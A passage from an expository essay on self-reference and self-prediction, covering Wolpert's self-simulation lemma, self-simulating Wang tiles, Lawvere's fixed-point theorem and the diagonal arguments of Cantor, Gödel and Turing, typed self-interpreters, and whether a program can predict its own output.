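Unlike the step count, this argument holds even if the computer takes shortcuts. But it does require the computer to write the answer out in full. A short note of the source code, the input and a step number would also specify the whole memory, but Wolpert's definition doesn't count such a compressed description as a simulation. Wolpert leaves open how much later than $\Delta t$ the fastest simulation would finish. Because of this delay, the lemma doesn't contradict his earlier theorem that no predictor can foresee everything about a world that contains it.

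The lemma is easier to satisfy than it sounds. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer reads the initial state of the environment, then has no further contact with it and only counts steps until $\Delta t$. Its own state at $\Delta t$ is easy to describe because it consists of the original reading and a counter reading $\Delta t$. Afterwards, the computer calculates the state the environment had at $\Delta t$ and adds it to its memory, which then contains the complete state of the world at $\Delta t$.

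Wolpert concedes that one might call this a mild form of cheating, and gives a version in which the computer works continually. At step $t_2$ its memory holds the state of the world at an earlier step $t_1$, at $t_3$ it holds the state at $t_2$, and so on. The computer never has to copy its own earlier memory because it only adds to what is already there.

Wolpert writes that if the lemma applied to us, there would be an infinite regress of copies of us in nested computers. But a finite run can contain only finitely many levels. Each simulated computer has had less time than the one simulating it, as in the example with the tenfold slowdown, so the series eventually reaches one that hasn't simulated anything. The computer that only counts until $\Delta t$ contains no copies at that time.

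The lemma also contradicts the popular belief that each level of simulation must be computationally weaker than the one above it, as the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) points out. In a self-simulation, both levels can compute the same things, although the simulated one runs more slowly. This holds only because the computer has unlimited memory.

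### Tiles that simulate their own rules

Mathematicians have constructed self-simulation in a much simpler setting than a universe. A Wang tile is a square with a color on each side. Copies of a finite set of tiles must cover an infinite plane so that touching sides have the same color. Durand and Romashchenko (2019), in *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type*, describe a set in which large blocks of tiles behave like single tiles of the same set. Every covering divides in exactly one way into blocks of $N$ by $N$ tiles. The pattern along each side of a block serves as that side's color, and the possible blocks correspond one to one with the tiles and fit together in the same ways.

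Each tile's colors include its row and column within the block, which forces the tiles to line up into blocks. Tiles in the middle of each side encode that side's color in bits, and lines of tiles carry these bits to a square area near the center, where each row of tiles represents one step of a universal machine. The tiles there fit together only if each row follows correctly from the one below. The machine runs a program that checks whether the block's four colors belong to a permitted tile. If they don't, the block can't be completed.

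The program's text is in the bottom row of the central area, with one bit on each tile. The set of permitted tiles therefore depends on the program's text, but the program has to check which tiles are permitted. Durand and Romashchenko use the idea behind Kleene's theorem to avoid this circularity. When a block represents the tile that carries bit $j$ of the program, the machine checks that the tile's bit matches the one in column $j$ of its own tape. They see "no chicken-and-egg paradox" because they can write that instruction before they know the program's full text.

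The program must fit inside the block, which is easy when $N$ is large. The colors take roughly $2\log_2 N$ bits, and a central area $(\log_2 N)^3$ tiles wide is enough. For blocks about a million tiles wide ($2^{20}$), this is about 40 bits and 8,000 tiles.

Because the blocks behave like tiles, they form larger blocks, which form still larger ones, and so on. Each copy is larger than the last, the reverse of Royce's series, and the infinite plane has room for all of them. Each block checks only its own four colors and never has to simulate the whole plane, so the step count isn't an obstacle. The large blocks follow the same rules as the tiles, but they don't have to form the same pattern. The plane therefore simulates its own rules exactly without containing a record of its own state.

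### The memory count

Wolpert's computer can always add memory, and the plane is infinite. Suppose instead that a world has a fixed memory of $n$ bits, and a part of it with $m$ bits is supposed to record the state of the whole. The world has $2^n$ possible states and the part has $2^m$, so if $m$ is smaller than $n$, there are too few records to give each state its own. In a world of 10 bits, a part with 7 bits has 128 possible records for 1,024 states, so each record has to stand for eight states on average. An agent that uses 400 of its 1,000 bits to record its whole memory has only one record for every $2^{600}$ states.

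The argument from Dedekind's definition excluded only a picture that matches its object part for part, but the memory count applies to any encoding. It allows an exception for compressible states, which have descriptions shorter than themselves, such as a million zeros in a row. Such states are rare because there are few short descriptions. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

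A world that starts from a simple state and follows simple deterministic laws visits only compressible states. It goes through one state per step, so an agent that has the laws and the starting state can specify any of the first trillion states with a 40-bit step number, however many bits the world has. The agent may not have enough memory, though, to work out what that state contains.

Wolpert's lemma is consistent with the memory count because the computer describes time $\Delta t$ at a later time, after its memory has grown. In a world of fixed size, new memory would have to come out of the environment, so the growth would have to stop. The computer also has to store a complete state of its environment, so a laptop that simulated its own world in this way would need at least enough memory to describe everything around it, unless the description could be compressed.

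### Learning about oneself by observation

A quine contains its own text because someone wrote it that way, and Wolpert's computer has the laws of its world for the same reason. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, ask what a finite physical system can learn about itself by observation. Information reaches the system through a boundary that carries a limited number of bits. To interpret those bits, the system needs an internal standard, much as a person needs a ruler to measure length. Fields and colleagues call this standard a quantum reference frame and show that, apart from trivial cases, it has more components than the number of bits it reads.

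Suppose the standard reads 8 bits and has 100 components. According to the theorem, a system can't use this standard to determine how many components the standard has, how many bits it reads or how it responds to every input. The proof is that the standard doesn't have access to enough bits to count its own components. The system can't determine these things about its other standards either. Adding a component to monitor the rest doesn't help, because the monitor has the same limits.

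The shortage of bits alone wouldn't keep a system from having the right number. The program that prints its own length, 67, needs only 7 bits to store that number. But it calculates the number from its text, and the theorem is about knowledge that comes from observation. For non-quantum systems, Fields and colleagues derive the same result from an older theorem by Moore, which shows that no finite series of observations can determine what function a sealed box computes. If a box has output 0 a thousand times, it may still contain a counter that makes it output 1 the next time.

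Fields and colleagues conclude that a system can't construct a complete self-model from its observations or test one against them, so self-models can only be heuristic. This is compatible with Wolpert's lemma because his computer starts with a program that already contains the laws of its world, and it reads the complete state of its environment. In the physical systems that Fields and colleagues consider, the boundary carries far fewer bits than the environment's complete state contains.

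Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can build its own text, but not that the machine running it still matches that text. Suppose a fault flips one bit in a factory robot's instructions but leaves the stored template unchanged. The robot will go on building the original source code. A routine that compares the instructions in memory with that text would catch the error, unless the fault was in the routine itself.

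## What do the diagonal arguments of Cantor, Gödel, Turing and Lawvere prove?

A program can contain its own text and compute from it anything computable. Diagonal arguments show that some things are not computable, by constructing an item missing from a supposedly complete list.

Cantor published his diagonal argument in 1891, although the mathematician Paul du Bois-Reymond had used one before him, as nLab's *diagonal argument*, a page in an online encyclopedia of category theory, points out. Suppose that four programs each take the number of a program as input and answer 0 or 1:

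| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Program 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The bold entries on the diagonal are 0, 1, 0, 1. Flipping each of them gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which isn't the row of any program because it differs from program 1's row on input 1, from program 2's row on input 2, and so on.

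A table of four programs and four inputs must omit some rows, because four columns allow 16 different rows. But the construction finds a missing row in a table of any size, including an infinite one. Adding a fifth program that answers 1, 0, 1, 0 doesn't complete the table. The fifth program is also a fifth input, so the diagonal gets a new entry and there is a new missing row.

### Lawvere's theorem

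Lawvere found a common form for Cantor's argument and several later ones in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (1969, reprinted in 2006). Let $A$ be a set whose elements label both the rows and the columns of a table, let $Y$ be the set of possible entries, and let $E(a,x)$ be the entry in row $a$ and column $x$. An element $a$ names a function $f: A \to Y$ if row $a$ lists the values of $f$, that is, if $E(a,x) = f(x)$ for every $x$ in $A$.

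**Theorem.** If the elements of $A$ name every function from $A$ to $Y$, then every function from $Y$ to $Y$ has a fixed point.

The proof takes four lines:

1. Take any function $t$ from $Y$ to $Y$, and let $f(x) = t(E(x,x))$.
2. Some element $a$ names $f$, so $E(a,x) = t(E(x,x))$ for every $x$.
3. Choosing $x = a$ gives $E(a,a) = t(E(a,a))$.
4. Therefore $E(a,a)$ is a fixed point of $t$.

The contrapositive of this result is Cantor's argument. If some function $t$ on $Y$ has no fixed point, the elements of $A$ can't name every function, and line 1 defines one that has no name. In the table of four programs, $Y$ contains 0 and 1, and $t$ swaps them. So $t$ has no fixed point, and the function $f$, whose values are 1, 0, 1, 0, has no name.

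In its direct form, the theorem yields self-reference, because a fixed point of $t$ equals its own image under $t$. The proof finds this fixed point by applying a function to its own name. The quine's `t % t` and the $s(d,d)$ in the proof of Kleene's theorem do the same thing.

For ordinary sets, the forward reading applies in almost no cases. If $Y$ contains two different elements, $p$ and $q$, then the function that sends $p$ to $q$ and everything else to $p$ has no fixed point. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2026) concludes that the theorem's condition can hold only if $Y$ has exactly one element. The theorem becomes useful when only some functions count. Lawvere stated it for categories, which consist of objects and permitted maps between them, so "every function" can mean every computable function or every function definable in a certain language. The proof still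 works as long as the function in line 1 is permitted. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (Yanofsky, 2003) remarks that the proof needs a name only for that function.

| Result | $A$ | $Y$ | $E(a,x)$ | $t$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | any set | 0 and 1 | 1 if $x$ is in the subset that $a$ names | swap 0 and 1 | some subset has no name |
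| Russell | sets | 0 and 1 | 1 if $x$ is a member of $a$ | swap 0 and 1 | no set contains exactly the sets that aren't members of themselves |
| Diagonal lemma (Gödel, Tarski) | formulas with one blank | sentences | $a$ with the code number of $x$ in its blank | turn $S$ into "the code number of $S$ has property $P$" | some sentence is equivalent to "my code number has property $P$" |
| Turing | programs | "halts" and "runs forever" | what $a$ does when given the text of $x$ | swap the two | no program halts exactly on the programs that run forever on their own text |
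| Kleene and Rogers | programs | programs | a program that runs $a$ on $x$, then runs the resulting text | any computable transformation of programs | some program behaves like its own transformed version |

The rows for Cantor, Russell and Turing use the contrapositive of the theorem. Bertrand Russell's paradox arises only if every property has to define a set. Yanofsky compares it to the paradox of a village barber who shaves exactly the villagers who don't shave themselves, where the solution is that no such village exists.

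The diagonal lemma and the theorems of Kleene and Rogers use Lawvere's theorem forwards, to show that fixed points exist, but with a looser idea of sameness. Two sentences count as the same if a theory proves them equivalent, and two programs if they behave alike. Higuchi warns against treating equivalent sentences as a single object, because their code numbers differ and one can be even while the other is odd. The safe method is to carry out the construction on the texts themselves and claim equivalence only for the result.

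### Sentences about their own code numbers

Gödel gave every formula of arithmetic a code number, so that formulas about numbers could also describe formulas. Let $P$ be any property of numbers that the language of arithmetic can express. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence $G$ for which a theory with enough arithmetic proves

$$G \leftrightarrow P(\ulcorner G \urcorner),$$

where $\ulcorner G \urcorner$ is the code number of $G$.

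The construction of $G$ starts with this formula, whose blank is $v$: "Putting the number $v$ into the blank of formula number $v$ gives a sentence whose code number has property $P$." This formula has its own code number, say 5,000. Putting 5,000 into its blank gives $G$, a sentence about the result of putting 5,000 into the blank of formula number 5,000. That result is $G$ itself.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns consistent theories that include ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. In the proof, Gödel let $P$ be "is not the code number of a provable sentence". The sentence $G$ is then equivalent to the statement that $G$ has no proof in the theory.

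- If the theory proved $G$, it could also check that proof and conclude that $G$ is provable. That contradicts $G$, so the theory would be inconsistent.
- If the theory proved the negation of $G$, it would prove that a proof of $G$ exists when there is none. A theory that makes no false claims of this kind can't do that.

So the theory leaves $G$ undecided. J. Barkley Rosser later showed that consistency alone is enough for incompleteness. Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, needs further argument.

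Tarski's theorem applies the lemma to the property "is not the code number of a true sentence". Suppose that a formula $\mathrm{True}$ defined truth within arithmetic, so that the theory proved $\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner S \urcorner) \leftrightarrow S$ for every sentence $S$. The lemma would give a sentence $L$ equivalent to "$L$ is not true", which would make $L$ equivalent to its own negation. A consistent theory therefore has no such formula for its own language. As Higuchi notes, the theorem doesn't prevent a theory from defining truth for a restricted part of its language, or a stronger theory from defining it for the whole.

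Lawvere derived incompleteness from Tarski's theorem. If a theory proved or refuted every sentence, and its statements about which sentences it can prove were correct, then "is provable" would define truth within the theory, which Tarski's theorem rules out. In an incomplete theory, "is not provable" is a different operation from "not". Negation has no fixed point in a consistent theory, but "is not provable" has one, the sentence $G$.

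### "Runs forever" as a value

Computing has a similar escape. Consider first a language in which every program halts with the answer 0 or 1, and suppose that some program $F$ can evaluate them all, so that $F(a,x)$ is the answer of program $a$ on input $x$. If $F$ always halts, so does the program that computes $1 - F(x,x)$. If that program is number $a$ in the language, then

$$F(a,a) = 1 - F(a,a).$$

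This is a contradiction, because neither 0 nor 1 equals its own opposite. So no program that always halts can evaluate every program that always halts.

Now allow programs that run forever, and replace $F$ with a universal machine $U$. Let $d$ be the program that takes a text $x$, runs program $x$ on its own text, waits for the answer and then reverses it, outputting 1 if the answer was 0 and otherwise 0. Running $d$ on its own text gives the same equation as before. This time there is no contradiction, because there is a third possibility besides the two outputs:

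| Answer of program $x$ on its own text | Answer of $d$ on $x$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| none, it runs forever | none, $d$ runs forever |

A program that waits for an answer in order to reverse it runs forever if no answer comes. Running forever is therefore a fixed point of reversal, and $d$ does this when run on its own text. It starts an endless series of simulations, like the agent that tries to simulate its whole current run.

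Changing the last row so that $d$ outputs 0 if program $x$ runs forever leaves the reversal with no fixed point among the three possibilities. By the theorem, no program computes this revised $d$. But a program that could test whether any given program halts could compute it. The program would check whether $x$ halts on its own text, output 0 if not, and otherwise run $x$ and reverse the answer. So no program can perform this test, which is Turing's halting theorem. Turing's argument also limits what a program can predict about its own output.

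If "runs forever" counts as a value, every computable operation has a fixed point, and Rogers's version of the recursion theorem follows. Let $E(a,x)$ be the text of a program that first runs $a$ on $x$ and then runs whatever text comes out. Writing this text always takes finite time, even if running $a$ on $x$ would take forever. For any computable transformation $f$ of programs, some program $b$ turns $x$ into $f(E(x,x))$. The program $E(b,b)$ runs $b$ on $b$, obtains $f(E(b,b))$ and runs that, so $E(b,b)$ and $f(E(b,b))$ behave the same way. In a language where every program has to halt, $E(a,x)$ would sometimes be a program the language doesn't allow.

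The fixed point can be a program that halts. If $f$ turns each program into one that prints the original program's text, the fixed point is a quine, which halts. The factorial function, which has a value for every natural number, is also a fixed point. The operation it is a fixed point of takes a partial table of factorials and produces a new one by setting $0! = 1$ and $(n+1)! = (n+1) \times n!$ wherever the old table has $n!$. Applying it once to an empty table gives $0!$, a second application adds $1!$, and a third adds $2!$. An empty entry only means that the computation hasn't reached it yet.

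Higuchi works through a model in which all such operations have names. Each number stands for a rule of the form "if the input contains all the numbers in this list, output this number." The number 14 is the rule "always output 4", and 98 is the rule "output 7 if the input contains 1 and 2". The set {14, 98} therefore represents a function that turns {1} into {4} and {1, 2} into {4, 7}. Since the set consists of numbers, it can also be an input to itself or to any other set of rules.

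A possibly infinite set of rules names each function of this kind, so by Lawvere's theorem each function has a fixed point. The model contains infinitely many different sets, which makes it a nontrivial example of the forward reading. It avoids contradiction because more input never removes an output. Taking a set's complement breaks that rule, so it isn't a permitted function.

### How little the argument needs

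Lawvere's theorem applies widely because its proof uses few operations. Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, looked for the minimum set of operations needed. The argument has to copy an input $x$ to form the pair $(x,x)$, and then apply $E$ and $t$. It never has to recover one member of a pair by discarding the other, or to regroup a triple.

Roberts illustrates this with functions between countably infinite sets that produce each output from only finitely many inputs. Copying is such a function. Discarding half of a pair isn't, because infinitely many pairs have the same first member. But if $E$ is a function of this kind with whole-number values, so is the function that sends $x$ to $E(x,x) + 1$, and it differs from every row of $E$'s table. This means an agent couldn't avoid diagonal arguments by never discarding information. Preventing copying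 would block both this proof and the quine.

The argument doesn't need self-application either. Yanofsky observes that the missing row must differ from each existing row somewhere, but not necessarily on the diagonal. In the table of four programs, we can reverse program 2's answer on input 1, program 1's on input 2, program 4's on input 3 and program 3's on input 4. All four answers are 1, so the new row is 0, 0, 0, 0, which is not in the table. This construction uses no program's answer about itself, so a rule against programs examining themselves would not block this form of the argument.

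Lawvere's theorem rules out a complete list of exact names but allows a list of approximations. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* gives an example with infinite sequences of points on a circle. A countable list of sequences can approximate every sequence, in the sense that for any finite number of terms and any margin of error, some sequence on the list comes that close. Rotating the circle by 90 degrees leaves no point fixed, so the diagonal argument produces a sequence that isn't on the list, though sequences on the list still approximate it as closely as one likes.

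### Beliefs about beliefs

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler published a two-person diagonal argument in 2006. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) shows how it follows from Lawvere's.

Ann and Bob each have a set of possible states of mind. In each of her states, Ann considers certain states of Bob possible and rules out the others, and Bob does the same with hers. Ann *believes* that Bob has some property if he has it in every state she considers possible. She *assumes* it if she also considers every state with that property possible. Suppose Bob is generous in exactly two of his states. If Ann considers just one of these possible and rules out all his other states, she believes he is generous but does not assume it. If she considers exactly those two possible, she assumes it.

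Now let $D$ be the following property of Ann's states: in every state of Bob that she considers possible, Bob rules out her actual state. Roughly, Ann thinks that Bob is wrong about her. Could Ann be in a state $x$ where she considers at least one state of Bob possible and believes that Bob assumes $D$?

- If $x$ has property $D$, then Bob, in any state Ann considers possible, considers all the $D$ states possible, including $x$. But $D$ requires him to rule $x$ out.
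- If $x$ doesn't have property $D$, then Bob rules $x$ out in every state Ann considers possible, because he considers only $D$ states possible. But then $x$ has property $D$.

Brandenburger and Keisler concluded that no model of two people's beliefs can have, for every property that the model's ordinary logical language can express, a state that assumes that property. Game theorists use this type of completeness condition when they analyze how players reason about one another.

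In this argument, Ann considers her own state only indirectly, by considering Bob, who considers her. Abramsky and Zvesper combine the two steps into one table, whose rows and columns are both states of Ann. The entry for $x$ and $x'$ is 1 if Ann, in state $x$, considers possible a state of Bob in which he considers $x'$ possible, and 0 otherwise. Property $D$ swaps the 0s and 1s on the diagonal of this table. The same construction works for longer chains, such as Ann believing that Bob believes that Carol assumes something about Ann.

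The impossibility depends on negation. Brandenburger and Keisler constructed a model that is complete for a language with "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes" but no "not". Abramsky and Zvesper explain that such a model is possible because, without negation, making part of a statement true never makes the whole statement false, and operations with this property have fixed points, as in the model built from rules. Ann and Bob could form complete assumptions about each other in that language, but they couldn't express property $D$.

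### Languages in which every program halts

*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for System Fω, a language in which every program halts. A self-interpreter is an interpreter written in the language it interprets. Programming-language researchers had widely believed that a language in which every program halts can't have one, because no program that always halts can evaluate every program that always halts.

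In the typed language System Fω, every value has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and a program is illegal if it gives a function an input of the wrong type. In Brown and Palsberg's representation, the code of a program also has a type that depends on the program. The code of a function from numbers to numbers isn't a number, so the function can't take its own code as input. The diagonal argument needs the expression $E(x,x)$, where $x$ is both the code of a function and the input to that function, but the type checker rejects the obvious ways of writing it.

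Verkleij (2021), in *A study in meta*, describes a simple interpreter of this sort, which Brown and Palsberg present before their own. The encoding inserts an undefined function `id` at every point where the program applies a function to an input. The program `double 3` becomes `id double 3`, which can't run until `id` is defined. The interpreter defines `id` as the function that returns its input unchanged, so the program becomes `double 3` again and outputs 6. Brown and Palsberg's full version leaves several such functions undefined, so that other programs can define them differently and do something with the code besides running it.

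*A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (Andrej Bauer, 2016) shows that Brown and Palsberg's definition allows a self-interpreter for practically any always-halting language that has numbers and pairs. A program's code can be a pair of a code number and the program's final value. The interpreter ignores the number and returns the value. Bauer conceded that this trick abuses the definition and that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has structural qualities the trick lacks, and he asked for a definition that would capture those qualities.

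The usual impossibility proof tacitly assumes that the codes of all programs have a single type, such as numbers, and it is correct under that assumption. *fuelled self reducer* (2025) cites a theorem of Bauer's that no program in System T, a simple language whose programs always halt, can take the code number of any System T program and compute the code number of its result. The paper therefore turns to a limited version of such a program.

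In *Typed Self Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, Brown and Palsberg (2017) distinguish between a self-recognizer, which recovers a program from its code, and a self-evaluator, which produces the code of the program's result. Their 2016 interpreter is a self-recognizer.

Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, argue that real interpreters instead receive a program as plain text, check its types themselves and report an error if the check fails. All texts have the same type, so a program can always combine a text with itself, and the diagonal argument works again. They prove that System Fω has no interpreter of this kind if the language also has an operation that joins the code of a function to the code of its input. They stress that this is consistent with Brown and Palsberg's result, since the two results use different definitions.

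An agent that reads its own source code as text is in the situation Ding and Zhang describe. If its language allows only programs that halt, the agent can't contain an interpreter that takes the text of any program in the language and computes its result. The agent can still build its own source code, as Jones's TINY programs do, and it can run any program for a limited number of steps.

### Citing the theorem against every self-model

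A program can print its own length, and Yanofsky's paper derives a program that outputs its own description. Yanofsky's summary of the results, that "there will be trouble when things deal with their own properties," is therefore too broad.

Cantor's argument shows that an agent can't use its states to name every function of those states. This rules out all self-models only if a self-model has to name every such function, as people who cite the theorem against self-models assume. An agent with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 states, and there are $2^{1024}$ yes-or-no functions of those states, so it can't have a separate state for each function. But it may need only a few of them, such as whether its battery is low, and the argument doesn't show that any of those lacks a name.

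To use the theorem as an objection to a particular agent, one has to show that the agent can compute a function without a fixed point and applies it to the output of its own model. Such a function can exist without being computable. For example, a reversal that turns "runs forever" into 0 has no fixed point, but no program computes it. Whether a reversal has a fixed point also depends on the set of possible outputs. If the model gives a probability $p$ instead of a yes or no, the reversal $1 - p$ has the fixed point ½.

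For a diagonal argument to show that an agent can't predict its own action, the agent must also apply the function to its prediction. Swapping left and right has no fixed point, so if the agent with two buttons reads its prediction and presses the other button, the prediction is always wrong. But if the agent writes "left" and then presses left, it never applies the swap to its prediction, even though it can compute the swap. The row that the diagonal argument constructs then describes a different agent.

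## Can a program predict its own next output?

Some programs can predict their own next output, such as an agent that writes "left" and then presses left. But no predictor is right about every program, because Kleene's recursion theorem implies that for every predictor, there is an agent that makes that predictor wrong.

### The contrary program

Let a predictor be a program that takes the source code of any program, always halts, and outputs "left" or "right" as the button that the program will press. A contrary program obtains a prediction of its own output and then outputs something else. With the function `my_source()`, this takes four lines:

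```python
if predict(my_source()) == "left":
    press("right")
else:
    press("left")
```

The program contains the predictor's code as the function `predict`, so it can compute the prediction itself. Consider the task of taking a text $x$, running the predictor on $x$ and pressing the opposite button. This task is computable if the predictor is, so by Kleene's theorem some program $e$ performs it on its own text. If the predictor outputs "left" for $e$, then $e$ presses right, and if it outputs "right", $e$ presses left. So for every predictor $P$ there is a program $e$ that always presses a button other than $P(e)$.

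This proof doesn't involve programs that run forever. $P$ always halts, so $e$ always acts. $P$ is wrong about $e$, even though the only unusual thing $e$ does is consult $P$.

Turing's halting theorem limits predictors in the same way. If the two answers are "will press a button" and "will never press one", the contrary program runs forever after the first answer and presses left after the second. No program that always halts can therefore determine, for every agent, whether the agent will ever finish deciding. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) points out that Turing's 1936 questions were slightly different. He essentially proved that no program can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, or whether it will go on printing digits forever. The symbol question is equivalent to the halting problem. For example, one can edit any program to print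 a star just before it halts and at no other time, so that it prints a star exactly if it halts.

A prediction can also be a number, such as an upper bound on how many times an agent will press left. Suppose each agent faces situations numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and presses left in only finitely many of them. Fenner proves that no program can compute such a bound from an agent's code, even if it only has to be right about agents of this type. The contrary agent would use the program to compute its own bound $n$, then press left in only the first $n+1$ situations.

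### One program for each predictor

The proof provides a program for each predictor. It doesn't provide one program that every predictor gets wrong, and no such program exists. If a program presses left, then the predictor that outputs "left" whatever its input is right about that program. The order of "every" and "some" makes the difference:

- For every predictor, some program makes it wrong. This is true.
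- Some program makes every predictor wrong. This is false.

A different predictor can easily be right about the contrary program $e$, which does the opposite of what $P$ predicts. For example, a predictor $Q$ that runs $P$ and reverses its answer is right about $e$. But $Q$ is wrong about every program that $P$ gets right, and it has a contrary program of its own.

A small change even lets the contrary program predict itself:

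```python
p = predict(my_source())
note = "right" if p == "left" else "left"
press(note)
```

The text is different now, but `my_source()` returns the new text, so $P$ is wrong again. The program's note is correct, though, and the program has it before it presses anything, so the program can predict its own output while still making $P$ wrong.

Adding an exception to $P$ for this one program doesn't repair it, because the new predictor has its own contrary program, just as adding a fifth row to Cantor's table created a new missing row. One exception also wouldn't correct all of $P$'s errors. A programmer can add any number of unused lines to the contrary program, and each version runs $P$ on its own text and does the opposite, so $P$ is wrong about infinitely many programs.

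In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applies the halting theorem to decision-makers, including people. He correctly states that one can predict some deciders all the time and all deciders some of the time, but not all deciders all the time. His summary then concludes that a decider can't know her own decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process that leads to it. This doesn't follow, because although any general method must fail for some decider, a particular decider may be easy to predict by a method that works only for her.

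Lloyd's appendix gives the example of a restaurant in Santa Fe where for years he studied the menu and always ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew the order in advance. She hadn't simulated his deliberation, and he could have used the same evidence to predict his order.

A weaker claim might hold for most programs. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture that a universal machine can reproduce the outputs of most programs only by some form of step-by-step simulation. They try several formal definitions but don't settle the conjecture. They note that the set of programs a machine must simulate this way may depend on the machine. A programmer can always build a shortcut for one program into a universal machine, as with the machine that output 7 for the self-simulating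 program.

### Predictions as fixed points

Whether an agent can have a correct prediction depends on how it reacts to one. Let $r(p)$ be the action the agent takes after it obtains the prediction $p$. The prediction is correct exactly if

$$r(p) = p,$$

so a correct prediction is a fixed point of the response function $r$. An agent with two buttons can have four response functions:

| Response | $r(\text{left})$ | $r(\text{right})$ | Correct predictions |
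|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | left | left | left |
| Always press right | right | right | right |
| Comply | left | right | left and right |
| Do the opposite | right | left | none |

Three of the four agents have a correct prediction. The compliant agent has two, because it does whatever it predicts. Its predictions are therefore reliable but useless for choosing between the buttons, since "left" is correct even if the left button sets off an alarm.

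With $n$ actions there are $n^n$ response functions, because each of the $n$ predictions can lead to any of the $n$ actions. In a function without a fixed point, each prediction leads to one of the other $n-1$ actions, so there are $(n-1)^n$ of these. Their share is

$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^n = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n,$$

which approaches $1/e$, or about 36.8%, as $n$ grows.

| Actions | Response functions | Without a correct prediction | Share |
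|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
| 4 | 256 | 81 | 31.6% |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,486,784,401 | 34.9% |

Berghammer, Desharnais and Winter (2025), in *Counting Specific Classes of Relations Regarding Fixed Points and Reflexive Points*, counted the functions with no fixed points for up to $n = 250$ actions. At $n = 250$, these are 36.7% of all functions. They also proved that exactly $\binom{n}{k}(n-1)^{n-k}$ functions have $k$ fixed points. For three actions, 8 functions have none, 12 have one, 6 have two and 1 has three. Each fixed point is a correct prediction, so the 27 functions have 27 correct predictions in total. The average is one per function for every $n$, because each of the $n$ possible predictions is correct for one function in $n$.

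Some agents may run forever after certain predictions, which makes $r$ a partial function. Berghammer and colleagues count $(n+1)^n$ partial functions, of which $n^n$ have no fixed point. With two buttons that is 4 out of 9, and the share again approaches $1/e$ as $n$ grows.

These numbers count functions, not how often real agents lack a correct prediction. The project page of *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* uses the same formula to argue that, on at least a quarter of inputs, every possible self-model of a system with a generic response function is wrong. It concludes that any sufficiently complex self-modeling system has an irreducible gap in its self-knowledge. The formula is correct if response functions are drawn uniformly at random, but engineers and evolution don't produce agents that way. Of the ten billion response functions on ten actions, only ten ignore the prediction entirely,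 yet agents that never look at predictions of themselves are common. A thermostat is one, and a model can predict it correctly on every input. Also, a self-model that keeps its output out of $r$, as the contrary program does with its note, can be right even when $r$ has no fixed point.

### When the prediction is a quantity

Economists studied the same equation before computer scientists did. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Grunberg and Modigliani asked in 1954 when a public prediction can come true even though it changes events. They distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't affect the outcome. If the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 and the response function is continuous (it has no jumps), a correct public prediction always exists. The function's graph runs unbroken from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where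 outcome and prediction are equal.

Suppose that a robot reads a forecast $\hat{y}$ of the share of its battery that it will use today, and that it economizes when the forecast is high. If it uses $0.9 - 0.5\hat{y}$, the forecast 0.6 is correct, since $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. If instead the robot uses 0.8 after any forecast below one half and 0.2 after any other, no forecast is correct. The jump at one half lets the response avoid the diagonal. (Probabilities are also numbers between 0 and 1, so predictors that may answer at random can escape some contrary programs.)

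A correct prediction may exist but be hard to find. One method is to start from a guess, work out the response and use that as the next guess. For the economizing robot, starting from 0, this gives 0.9, 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and further values that approach 0.6. However, *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* points out that finding a fixed point of a continuous response function is, in general, PPAD-complete. Such problems always have a solution, but researchers generally believe that no fast method finds one in every case.

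*The gate of self-address* (Sifnaios, 2026) analyzes the method of repeated guesses for programs with two possible outputs. For a single program, the guesses settle under three of the four response functions and alternate forever under the fourth, "do the opposite." When $n$ programs respond to predictions of one another, the guesses can fall into cycles of up to $2^n - 1$ rounds.

Three agents can produce a cycle of seven guesses. Ann presses left exactly if the predictions for Bob and Carol are the same, Bob presses the button predicted for Ann, and Carol presses the one predicted for Bob. If the first guess is that all three press right, the guesses return to it after seven rounds without ever being correct. The method fails here even though "all three press left" is a correct prediction, because Ann would then see two equal predictions and the others would copy "left". Sifnaios proves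 that deciding whether the guesses for a given network of programs will settle is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

### Wrong, silent or out of reach

So far every predictor has had to answer. A universal machine can serve as a predictor that sometimes gives no answer. It runs the program it receives and, if the program presses a button, reports which one. It is right about every program that presses a button. When the contrary program uses this predictor, both run forever, like the program that reversed a universal machine's answer about its own text. The machine makes no error, but nobody could tell from watching it whether an answer was still coming.

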